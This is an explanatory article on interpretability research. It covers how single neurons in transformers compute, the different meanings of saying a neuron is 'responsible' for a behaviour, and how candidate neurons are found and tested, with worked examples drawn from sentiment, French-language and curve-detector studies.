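# What it means to find a neuron responsible for a style or behaviour in a neural network

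## What a neuron computes and what "responsible" can mean

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. The units that do the computing are called neurons, and each one combines its inputs into a single number, its activation. Training adjusts the network's weights, often billions of them, until the network does its task well. Nobody chooses what each neuron does, so researchers have to find out afterwards what it contributes. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to do this.

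For more than a decade, researchers have reported single neurons that seem to do something recognisable. Some respond to dog heads, some to the sentiment of a text, and some change a chatbot's manner. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (November 2026), Chawla and Dhiman raised the activation of one neuron in the small language model Qwen3.5-4B to make a chat character more distant. Saying that this neuron is "responsible for coldness" can mean several things, some much easier to show than others, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what a neuron computes.

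### From the residual stream to an activation and back

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every token position carries a vector, an ordered list of numbers, typically a few thousand. Each block of the network takes this vector as input and adds the outputs of its attention part and its MLP part to it (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

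Attention moves information between positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. Qwen3.5-4B has 9,216 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 294,912 in total. After the last block, the model multiplies the residual stream by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score makes a token more likely to come next.

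In a plain MLP layer each neuron has two vectors of its own, a reading vector r and a write direction w. Both stay the same whatever the input. Write x for the residual stream at one position (the model rescales it first, a step that makes no difference here). The neuron then works in three steps:

1. It multiplies x and r entry by entry and adds up the products. The result, r · x, is large when x points in much the same direction as r.
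2. It passes that number through a nonlinearity. The classic choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the activation a.
3. It adds a times w to the residual stream.

In symbols:

a = ReLU(r · x)

new x = x + a w

The words "read", "write", "detect" and "fire" describe this arithmetic. A neuron fires when its activation is far from zero, and it detects whatever aligns with its reading vector.

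Current models mostly use gated layers, in which the neuron has a third vector, the gate g. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the formula for the variant in the Llama and OLMo models:

a = Swish(g · x) × (r · x)

Swish is a smoothed ReLU, z / (1 + e^−z). It is close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is very negative, and it never falls below about −0.28. So the gate reading g · x determines whether the neuron does much, and r · x determines how much and with which sign. Google's Gemma models use a slightly different curve.

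In a simplified example, the residual stream has only three entries, and we assign each a meaning, though a real model's entries don't come with meanings. The first is positive when the text is at a greeting. The second is positive for formal text and negative for casual text. The third raises the score of "Dear" when positive and of "Hey" when negative. The neuron has g = (1, 0, 0), r = (0, 2, 0) and w = (0, 0, 0.5).

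| Text so far | x | g · x | r · x | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a formal letter | (3, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 5.72 | (0, 0, 2.86) |
| Start of a note to a friend | (3, −1, 0) | 3 | −2 | −5.72 | (0, 0, −2.86) |
| Middle of a legal contract | (−3, 1, 0) | −3 | 2 | −0.28 | (0, 0, −0.14) |

In the formal letter the neuron pushes the model towards "Dear", and in the note towards "Hey". In the contract the gate is shut, so the neuron has almost no effect. A plain ReLU neuron with the same r and w would have an activation of 2 in both the letter and the contract, so it would also push towards "Dear" in the contract, where the word doesn't belong. Its activation in the note would be 0, because a ReLU neuron can't subtract its write direction.

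Activation alone does not measure how much a neuron contributes. A neuron adds its activation a times its write direction w, so a modest activation with a long write direction can contribute more than a large activation with a short one. Chawla and Dhiman therefore multiply activations by the length of the write direction before they compare neurons. The added vector directly shifts the final token scores and also changes what every later layer reads.

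### Two poles, one address

Since a gated neuron's activation takes both signs, the neuron has two poles, and the toy neuron shows that they can do opposite things. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat every neuron as two features for this reason, one for each sign. The algebra behind the split is short. When the gate is well open, Swish(z) is nearly z, so the activation is nearly the product (g · x)(r · x), and that product equals a quarter of

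((g + r) · x)² − ((g − r) · x)²

Inputs along g + r therefore drive the neuron strongly positive, and inputs along g − r drive it strongly negative. For the toy neuron, these inputs are (1, 2, 0), a formal greeting, and (1, −2, 0), a casual one. Shabalin and Piotrowski find that the two input directions are roughly at right angles in real models, so the two poles need not concern the same subject.

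A neuron's highest activations can give an incomplete picture of what it responds to. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron that activates at about +2.7 on formal text about positive and negative signs and on code with comparison operators. Its positive activations promote words such as "negative". On sentences like "it wasn't until 1817 that the city…", the same neuron reaches −4.53. Anyone who looked only at its highest activations would describe it as a neuron for negation and polarity, and would miss the texts on which its activation is largest in magnitude.

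Which pole counts as positive is arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both r and w doesn't change a gated neuron's behaviour.

A neuron's name is equally uninformative, because it only gives the neuron's position in one particular model. L9N7515, the neuron in Chawla and Dhiman's chat character, is neuron 7515 of layer 9, with both counted from zero, so it sits in the tenth layer. The *Neuron Persona Library* uses the same scheme to index its online collection of Qwen3-8B's answers to "Who are you?", recorded while pushing each of the model's 442,368 neurons in turn. Even within a layer the order is arbitrary, since swapping two neurons together with all their weights would leave the network computing the same thing.

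### Why look at single neurons at all

The activations of one MLP layer at one position form a vector too, and each neuron is one axis of that space. A feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, could lie along any direction in it. For example, 0.6 of one neuron plus 0.8 of another is as valid a direction as either neuron alone. We therefore need a reason to expect features to line up with individual neurons.

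In the residual stream, hardly anything distinguishes the coordinate axes from other directions. If we rotate the whole space, and every vector that reads from it or writes to it in the same way, the model's output does not change. Inside the MLP layer, the nonlinearity breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have values of 1 and −1 before ReLU, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotating first changes the result, so the neuron axes differ from all other directions.

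Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, sets of connected units that together carry out one computation. They found that circuits made of neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which don't form a privileged basis. They hypothesize that this difference is the likely reason. A privileged basis only encourages features to line up with neurons, so it gives a reason to check single neurons without establishing what any particular one does.

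### Five claims in one word

Suppose someone says that neuron N is responsible for behaviour X. The speaker may have any of these in mind:

- N is *selective* for X. It fires when X is present and seldom otherwise.
- N is *necessary* for X. Without its contribution, X weakens or disappears.
- N is *sufficient* for X. Raising its activation, with everything else left alone, brings X about.
- N is *specific* to X. Changing its activation changes X and little else.
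- The *route* from N to X is understood. Someone can follow N's output through the later layers to the words that make up X.

A researcher can check selectivity just by observing the model as it runs. Testing necessity, sufficiency or specificity requires changing the activation and comparing the results, and checking the route requires tracing it through the weights.

None of the five senses of "responsible" implies another. For example, a chatbot might write prose unless a user asks for a poem, and five of its neurons might each have been known for a time as "the verse neuron". Researchers might have traced how only one of them, neuron E, works.

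Neuron A fires almost only on verse. When researchers switch it off, the network still writes poems, because another neuron one layer later picks up the same rhymes. When they increase Neuron A's activation in the middle of a recipe, the network still writes a recipe. Neuron A is responsible for verse only in the sense that it is selective for it.

Neuron B fires in any text with short lines, including poems, shopping lists, addresses and computer code. Switching B off makes the chatbot's poems run together into prose, so B is necessary for them, but its lists and code run together too. Increasing B's activation produces only line breaks.

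Neuron C normally fires on text about weddings. Raising it to twenty times its usual value makes the chatbot answer every question in verse, including one about train times, which it now gets wrong. C is therefore sufficient to produce verse. But when a user simply asks for a poem, C stays near zero and switching it off doesn't make the poem worse, so C plays no part in how the chatbot ordinarily writes verse.

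Neuron D fires weakly on all kinds of text but affects only poems already under way. Raising its activation makes more of their lines rhyme and leaves every other kind of reply word for word the same, so its effect is specific. But its ordinary contribution is so small that removing D makes no noticeable difference, and no change to its activation turns prose into verse.

Neuron E responds to the ending "-ose" and adds a direction that raises the scores of "rose", "nose" and "those". Researchers have traced this path weight by weight, and it is part of how the chatbot rhymes. But E also fires on "-ose" in prose, several other neurons do the same thing, and activating E strongly fills any reply with the word "rose".

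These mismatches have ordinary causes. Networks hold the same information in several places, so a neuron can contribute to a behaviour without being necessary for it. A large push takes a neuron to values it never has on real text, so sufficiency at that level shows little about what the neuron does normally. Many behaviours share parts, so a neuron that affects one behaviour may not be specific to it. A claim that a neuron is responsible should therefore state which pole of the neuron it concerns, on what range of texts, and under how large a push.

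It also matters whether "selective" refers to the texts that activate a neuron or to what the neuron then adds. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neuron L28N2760 adds the token "John" when the text concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron activates, a kind of description that much earlier research relied on, does not mention John. The two subjects are unrelated, so the neuron looks unselective if judged by the texts that activate it, even though it adds the same token in both cases. This neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so "John" comes from the write direction with its sign reversed, and someone who examined only the positive direction would not find it.

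### Where the programme came from

The practice of giving individual neurons this much attention owes a lot to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay from a group at OpenAI who had spent thousands of hours studying neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. *Zoom In* compares this work to early microscopy and makes three claims, which it labels speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, often single neurons. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand. The third, called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. By their own account, the group had only anecdotal evidence for universality.

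Their showpiece was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at its own orientation. They gave seven arguments that these really are curve detectors:

- an image optimised to excite the neuron turns into a curve;
- the photographs that excite it most contain curves at the expected angle;
- artificial drawings of curves excite it, while straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly;
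- when a curve rotates, the neuron falls silent and the one for the next angle takes over;
- the weights leading into the neuron amount to a recipe for detecting curves;
- later neurons that use it detect things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals;
- weights set by hand according to this understanding largely reproduce the neuron's behaviour.

The first four arguments are about selectivity and the last three are about the route. None of them involves switching the neuron off to see what the classifier loses. That fits Olah and colleagues' claim that the neuron detects curves, but the same evidence would not show that a neuron is responsible for something the whole network does.

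They also found that one InceptionV1 neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called such neurons polysemantic and suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Much of the field concluded from this problem that the neuron was the wrong unit to study. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as three steps: decomposing a network into parts, describing what each part does and testing the descriptions. It presents splitting a network into its neurons as the naive way to take the first step. Many researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn a new list of features from the original network's activations.

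In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of the 2020 essay, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence for superposition and that most neuron poles in current language models have one main job. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), defines a neuron by its computational role, meaning which earlier neurons drive it and what later neurons do with its output. It treats any resemblance among the texts that fire the neuron as secondary.

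## How a candidate neuron is found

Models have too many neurons to inspect by hand (Qwen3.5-4B has 294,912), so a claim about a single neuron nearly always begins with an automatic search. The search takes a model, some texts and a definition of the behaviour, and returns a ranking of neurons. It can test every neuron, as the *Neuron Persona Library* did, but that took 884,736 replies to cover a single question. Most researchers use methods that need less computation. They look for neurons whose activation predicts a label, whose average activation differs between two sets of text, or whose removal would change the output according to a gradient-based estimate.

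### The sentiment neuron

Probably the best-known single neuron in a language model was found by accident. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte, which in plain English text is the next character.

The model was an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network that transformers have since replaced. It reads text one byte at a time and updates a memory of 4,096 numbers, called units, after each byte. Unlike an MLP neuron in a transformer, a unit carries its value over from one byte to the next, but the problem of finding the one that matters is the same.

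To see what the memory held, Radford and colleagues ran labelled reviews through the trained model, recorded the 4,096 values at the end of each review, and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the products and guesses "positive" if the total is high enough. They trained it with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and drives the weights of unhelpful units to zero. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's blog post about the work, reports that the team noticed the classifier was using surprisingly few units, looked closer and found one that predicted sentiment almost by itself.

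On IMDB film reviews, the values of this unit formed two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit held almost all the model's information about sentiment.

Radford and colleagues then had the model write reviews with the unit held at +1 or −1. At +1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 "A waste of time and money." The control was imperfect, since one of the negative samples opens with "Great little item" before complaining. They suspect this is because five-star reviews outnumber one-star reviews by more than five to one in the training data. Their evidence is a set of random samples, which is enough to show that the unit influences the text but not how often.

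Later work confirmed the unit and shrank the claim. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, retrained the classifier on four sets of reviews, each time with a different choice of units. The figures are percentages of reviews classified correctly:

| Units available | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
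| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on every set except the first, where accuracy rises slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained a classifier on each of 1,000 random groups of 100 units, and most of these classifiers did better than the sentiment neuron. Comparing 100 units with one favours the groups, but the result still shows that plenty of information about sentiment was elsewhere in the memory. The L1 penalty had hidden this because, when many units carry overlapping information, a classifier penalised for every weight will keep the most convenient unit and drop the others, whatever they contain.

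Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's inputs but did not change the language model. Their result therefore shows where in the model's memory a classifier can find sentiment, but not whether the model needs that unit to write an angry review.

They also found that the memory at the end of a text mostly reflects its last words, so the signal tracks the sentiment of the most recent passage better than that of the whole text. When they added "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence from the Stanford set, the accuracy of the classifier using all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews held up with one extra word but not with ten.

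In transformers, researchers have mostly found sentiment as a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any one neuron. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a single direction captures most of sentiment across a range of models, with positive text at one end and negative text at the other.

### Sparse probing

A probe is a classifier trained on a network's activations. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses k-sparse probes, which can use at most k neurons from one layer. The researcher chooses k in advance, whereas with an L1 penalty the number of units kept is a result of training. The researcher also supplies texts with a yes-or-no label, such as French or not French. The method returns the k neurons, a weight for each, and a score on held-out texts.

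Choosing the neurons is hard because a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 1.4 billion groups of three, too many to test individually. Gurnee and colleagues first shortlist the neurons whose average activation differs most between the two classes of input. For small groups, they then run an optimisation method that provably finds the best group on the shortlist. For larger groups, they start with many neurons and repeatedly drop those with the smallest weights.

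Each probe gets an F1 score, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really have the property, and recall is the share of texts with the property that the probe flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A probe that flags 100 texts, 80 of them French, out of 160 French texts has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.62. High recall with low precision suggests a neuron that responds to something broader than the label, or to several things. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns.

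Varying k, the number of neurons a probe can use, helps show how the model represents a property. If one neuron does nearly as well as a hundred, a single neuron may be dedicated to that property. If one neuron does badly but three do well, the cause could be superposition, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that it could equally be composition, in which each neuron represents a simpler property. For example, a model might represent living female soccer players with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer.

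"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" probed for more than 100 properties in seven models from the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One result was a neuron for French text. The search used European Parliament proceedings in many languages, averaged each neuron's activation over a whole passage, and picked the neuron that best predicted the language. This neuron fires throughout French passages and very little elsewhere, though it also fires on French names inside text in other languages.

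Gurnee and colleagues then set the neuron to zero on every token and measured the loss, a number that rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, the loss on French text rose by 8%. In the largest model, with about 524,000 neurons, zeroing one French neuron raised it by only 0.2%. The loss on text in other languages barely rose. Both neurons are selective for French, but removing the one in the large model has little effect, presumably because other neurons do overlapping work. A follow-up on German text, *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023), shows that the effect also varies between neurons within one Pythia model. Replacing the activation of neuron L3N669 with its average raised the loss on German by more than 10%, while doing the same to most of the other German neurons made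 little difference.

What a probe finds depends on the texts it is trained on, especially those without the property. Comparing politicians' names with random words may lead us to a neuron for people in general, while comparing them with other people's names may lead us to a neuron for anything political. Gurnee and colleagues met this problem with a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95. Paper titles made up less than half of everything that activated it. The rest were section titles, and their random sample of other tokens had contained few of these.

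*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) raises two more objections. The first is that many studies rank neurons with a probe and then judge the ranking with the same probe, which confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. The optimisation method in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* partly addresses this. The second objection is more fundamental. The paper shows that a probe can read information from a neuron that the model doesn't use. A better probe can't solve this, because probing doesn't test whether a neuron affects the model's output.

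### Contrast

A contrast search finds candidates without a classifier. The researcher collects two sets of text that differ in the property of interest, runs both through the model, and subtracts each neuron's average activation on one set from its average on the other. The neurons with the largest differences are the candidates. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* applies the same subtraction to whole activation vectors, comparing a model's responses that show a trait, such as flattery, with responses that do not. This gives a direction that represents the trait, with no attempt to reduce it to one neuron.

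Ranking neurons by the raw difference in mean activation favours those with large activations. Suppose neuron A averages 5.0 on cold replies and 3.0 on warm ones, with a standard deviation of 4 within each set. Neuron B averages 0.9 and 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A has the larger difference, 2.0 against 0.5, but its activations on the two sets overlap much more than B's do. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives a measure called Cohen's d, which is 0.5 for A and 2 for B, so B now ranks higher. But Cohen's d can favour neurons that change reliably while adding almost nothing to the residual stream. *DPN-LE* (2026), a method for controlling the personality of chatbots, therefore filters on both Cohen's d and the size of the activation. It uses 1,000 pairs of texts per trait, one high and one low in the trait, and keeps about 0.5% of the model's neurons. In a model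 the size of Llama-3-8B, that is still more than two thousand neurons, so a contrast search often finds a large group of neurons rather than a single one.

The subtraction works only if the two sets match in everything else. Cold replies tend to be short, so without a correction for length, neurons that respond to the ends of short messages will rank near the top in a search for coldness. Averaging can also hide a gated neuron. If its activation is +3 on half of the cold replies and −3 on the other half, its average is zero, the same as for a neuron that never fires. Treating positive and negative activations separately avoids this.

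Even with perfect matching, the subtraction can't distinguish neurons that help produce the coldness from neurons that fire because the text already contains cold words. Both behave differently when the trait is present, so the search finds both.

### Activation times gradient

In attribution, the researcher picks a prompt and one number from the model's output, usually the score of a particular next token, and estimates how much each neuron contributed to that number.

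The estimate uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when a neuron's activation changes by a tiny amount. A gradient of 2 means that raising the activation by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. Every deep-learning library can compute gradients, because training relies on them. Multiplying a neuron's activation by its gradient estimates how far the score would fall if the activation were zero. One forward pass through the network and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, are enough to make this estimate for all 294,912 neurons, whereas switching off each neuron in turn would take 294,912 runs.

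For a small example, suppose that the score of a token depends on three neurons with activations a = 3, b = 4 and c = 3:

score = 0.5a + 5 × min(b, 1) + 3 × max(c − 2, 0)

The second term stops growing once b reaches 1, and the third adds nothing to the score until c passes 2. Later layers of real networks produce both shapes. The score is 1.5 + 5 + 3 = 9.5.

| Neuron | Activation | Gradient | Activation × gradient | Actual fall when set to zero |
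|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

The estimate is right for A, zero for B and three times too high for C. B matters most, but its effect levels off at an activation of 1, so a tiny change to its current activation of 4 makes no difference to the score. This first-order estimate takes the slope at the current activation and follows a straight line down to zero. It is exact only when the score itself changes along a straight line.

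Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, use a more careful version that earlier researchers developed to look for "knowledge neurons", which might each store a particular fact. It moves the activation from zero to its real value in small steps, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the activation. For neuron B the gradient is 5 during the first quarter of the path and 0 afterwards, which averages 1.25, and 1.25 × 4 gives the correct 5. For C the average is 1, which gives the correct 3. Each step requires a backward pass, so for a single neuron it is quicker to set the activation to zero, which takes one run and gives the same answer. The method saves time only when many neurons move along the path together, and then the estimates for individual neurons are approximate again.

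Chen and colleagues applied the method to the chat version of Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, using 1,152 multiple-choice questions covering six school subjects and six languages. Because the model had to answer with an option letter, neurons that promote the letter "A" scored highly whatever the question was about. They therefore lowered the scores of neurons that turned up for many questions, and removed those that turned up most often. About 13 neurons per question remained for the school subjects and about 15 for the languages.

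The candidates were tested by changing their values and comparing the effect on the right answers to related questions with the effect on unrelated questions. When the neurons for the school subjects were boosted, the effect on related questions was 4.4 times as large. For the languages, it was 41.2 times as large. Randomly chosen neurons gave ratios of 1.0 and 2.0 respectively, and neurons chosen only for their high activation gave 1.0 and 1.1. Without the step that removes common neurons, the ratios fell to 2.8 and 10.4, so that step accounted for a good part of the success.

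Attribution needs a numerical target, so for a trait like coldness the researcher has to choose a stand-in, such as the difference between the log-probabilities of a cold reply and a warm one. The ranking of neurons will depend on that choice. The method extends well to narrower questions with a definite answer. Arora and colleagues also use gradient-based scores to trace circuits through several layers.

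### Luck in a large search

All these methods examine hundreds of thousands of neurons and report the best, so they can easily pick out neurons that match the behaviour by chance. For example, we might compare eight pairs of replies, one cold and one warm in each, and keep every neuron whose activation differs in the same direction in all eight pairs. If no neuron in Qwen3.5-4B has anything to do with coldness and the direction of each difference is a fair coin flip, a neuron passes with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. We should then expect about 2,300 of the 294,912 neurons to pass.

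Probes have the same problem. With ten French texts and ten English ones, an unrelated neuron has a 2 in 184,756 chance of activating more strongly on every text in one language than on any text in the other. Across 294,912 neurons, this happens about three times.

With twenty pairs instead of eight, the expected number of neurons that pass by chance falls below one. Testing on held-out texts, which played no part in the search, also removes such neurons. If the 2,300 that passed by chance on the first eight pairs have to show the same direction in eight new pairs, about nine remain, and a third set of eight would probably leave none. Held-out texts also give a more accurate score for the top-ranked neuron. Its score on the search texts is too high on average, because it ranked first partly by chance. For this reason Gurnee and colleagues report F1 on a separate test set.

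Testing on held-out texts can't remove a flaw they share with the original texts. If the same person writes all the pairs and always makes the cold reply shorter, a neuron for short replies will pass every round of testing.

Random-neuron controls test whether interfering with any neurons would have had the same effect. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), researchers looking for neurons involved in grammar selected 5,228 out of 458,752. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the next predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average. Disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it in 3.6%. One random draw might be unusually harmless, so *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), which examines how text in one language affects a model's grammar in another, compares its ablations with five separate random draws.

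Outperforming random neurons is fairly weak evidence, because most neurons contribute little to any given text. A fairer control uses neurons from the same layer that contribute about as much as the candidate, and Chen and colleagues' unrelated questions help check whether the effect is specific. Neither control measures how high a neuron could score in the search by chance. To estimate that, researchers can randomly shuffle the "cold" and "warm" labels and rerun the entire search, repeating both steps a few hundred times. A real candidate should score above nearly all the top scores from these shuffled searches.

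## Testing what makes a neuron fire

The label a researcher was searching for, such as "cold replies", may be a poor fit for the neuron the search finds. The neuron might fire only on cold replies that contain a refusal, for example. Researchers need further tests to find its trigger, the property of the input that makes it fire. These tests all measure the neuron's selectivity, not its effect on the output.

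### Ways to look for a trigger

Most researchers start with top-activating examples. They run a large set of texts or images through the network, record the neuron's activation on each, and read the ten or twenty with the highest activations. If nearly all of these are apologies, they use "apologies" as the working description. The method takes little compute and needs no labels. But twenty examples out of a million are a tiny part of what the neuron fires on, and an activation is a single number for the whole input, so it doesn't show which part of the input produced it.

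For image models, researchers can also generate an image that strongly activates the neuron, a method called feature visualisation. They start from random noise, compute how the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly, move every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat. The resulting image contains what drives the neuron, without the things that merely accompany it in photographs. Text is harder to optimise because tokens can't be changed slightly, so the procedure has to try replacing whole tokens. In both cases, the result may be unlike ordinary data, and the neuron's response to it is then a poor guide to its usual behaviour.

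Synthetic stimuli are inputs written to differ in a single property. For a supposed apology neuron, a researcher might compare "I'm sorry I missed your call" with "I'm glad I missed your call". If the activation falls from 6 to 0, mentioning a missed call isn't enough to make the neuron fire. Changing the property in small steps gives what neuroscientists call a tuning curve, a plot of the neuron's response against that property.

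In the most laborious method, the researcher samples inputs from every level of the neuron's activation range, weak as well as strong, and labels them without seeing the activations. For a gated neuron, this range includes negative activations.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall, the two fractions used to grade a probe, can also grade a description of a neuron. Precision is the fraction of the neuron's firings where the described concept is present, and recall is the fraction of the concept's occurrences where the neuron fires.

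Imagine testing the apology neuron on 10,000 chatbot replies, of which 200 contain an apology. The results depend on how high the activation has to be before it counts as firing:

| Activation counts as firing above | Replies that fire the neuron | Apologies among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 150 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 50 | 48 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

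In the first row, 100 of the 250 replies contain no apology (they might be condolences), and the neuron misses a quarter of the apologies. Someone who reads only the top twenty examples sees just the last row and wrongly concludes that the neuron detects apologies perfectly.

Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the test set. The neuron fires on 100 of the 9,800 replies without an apology, or about 1%. If half of the 10,000 replies had contained apologies and the neuron had fired at the same rates, it would have fired on 3,750 replies with an apology and about 51 without, for a precision of 0.99 instead of 0.60. A precision figure therefore means little unless we know what share of the test set contained the concept.

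Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use a toy case to show why neither number is enough alone. Their neuron sees pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and fires on the dogs and the cat. The description "animal" has a precision of 1, because every picture that fires the neuron shows an animal, but its recall is only 0.5. The description "dog" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.67. Only "pet" scores 1 on both. (Oikarinen and colleagues use the two names the other way round, because they treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron fires.)

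They then tested 18 measures that researchers use or could use to score descriptions. Starting from a description that fitted a neuron, they deleted half of its labels at random, or added random labels to double their number, and checked whether the score fell. Only five measures passed both checks: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union, which divides the number of inputs with both the concept and a firing neuron by the number with either. Researchers often show people the top examples and ask whether the description fits. This measures only precision, and its score never fell when labels were added. Correlation also failed when they computed it on half top examples and half random ones, a popular way to save money.

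### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The fullest early study of a trigger is Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), *Curve Detectors*. It covers ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues had examined in *Zoom In*. The group expected to need a week and spent months. They wanted to show that the neurons respond to curves and not to something that accompanies curves, that they respond to curves of many kinds, that they have no important second trigger, and that together they cover every orientation. Much of the work concerned a single neuron, 3b:379. The group confirmed the handover from one neuron to the next as a curve rotates, which *Zoom In* had described, and collected further evidence:

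- *Optimised images.* Every run of feature visualisation produced curves, even when the group rewarded the procedure for producing varied pictures. A neuron with unrelated triggers, such as InceptionV1's neuron for cat faces and car fronts, tends to yield more than one kind of picture.
- *Photographs from the whole range.* Below the strongest activations, the photographs show curves that are too flat or slightly off-angle. Values near zero, before the ReLU, come mostly from straight lines, and the most negative values come from curves turned more than 45 degrees away.
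- *Attribution.* Many of the strongest photographs show clocks, so 3b:379 could have been a clock detector. Its value before the ReLU is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, which makes it possible to compute each earlier neuron's exact share. Pictures made from these shares showed that the curves in the photographs excited the neuron.
- *Blind labelling.* Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images without seeing the activations. The four groups fell into clearly different parts of the activation range.

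- *Drawn curves.* Simple computer drawings raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness hardly mattered.
- *Drawn angles.* To check whether any shape with the right orientation would do, the group drew two lines meeting at an angle and rounded the corner in steps. The rounder the shape, the more strongly the neuron fired.
- *Reconstruction.* *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares the curve neurons with hand-set weights, which *Zoom In* had mentioned, with the originals on drawn curves. The responses are similar across a range of radii and orientations.

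Cammarata and colleagues chose not to publish a precision-recall curve because labelling errors would make the recall figure misleading. The neuron fires in about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and strong activations are very rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 has a clear curve that excites the neuron strongly, and the labeller wrongly reports a curve in 1% of the others. In a million images, the neuron would detect all 1,000 real curves but appear to miss about 10,000 more, so a perfect detector would have a measured recall of about 9%.

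The group instead weighted each activation level by its size as well as its frequency, which approximates how much each level contributes to the neuron's total output. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output. The group attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. That is plausible, because attribution revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as something else, but much of the neuron's output still has no confirmed trigger.

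Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could move a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. Short lines at right angles to the curve also excite the neurons, and the group had several hypotheses for why but favoured none. The ten neurons leave gaps at some orientations, and neurons for double curves partly fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes additional curve detectors, found with sparse autoencoders, that fill earlier gaps. Examining neurons one at a time had not revealed these detectors, so even the best-understood family of neurons was an incomplete list of the network's curve features.

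### Photograph, drawing and written name

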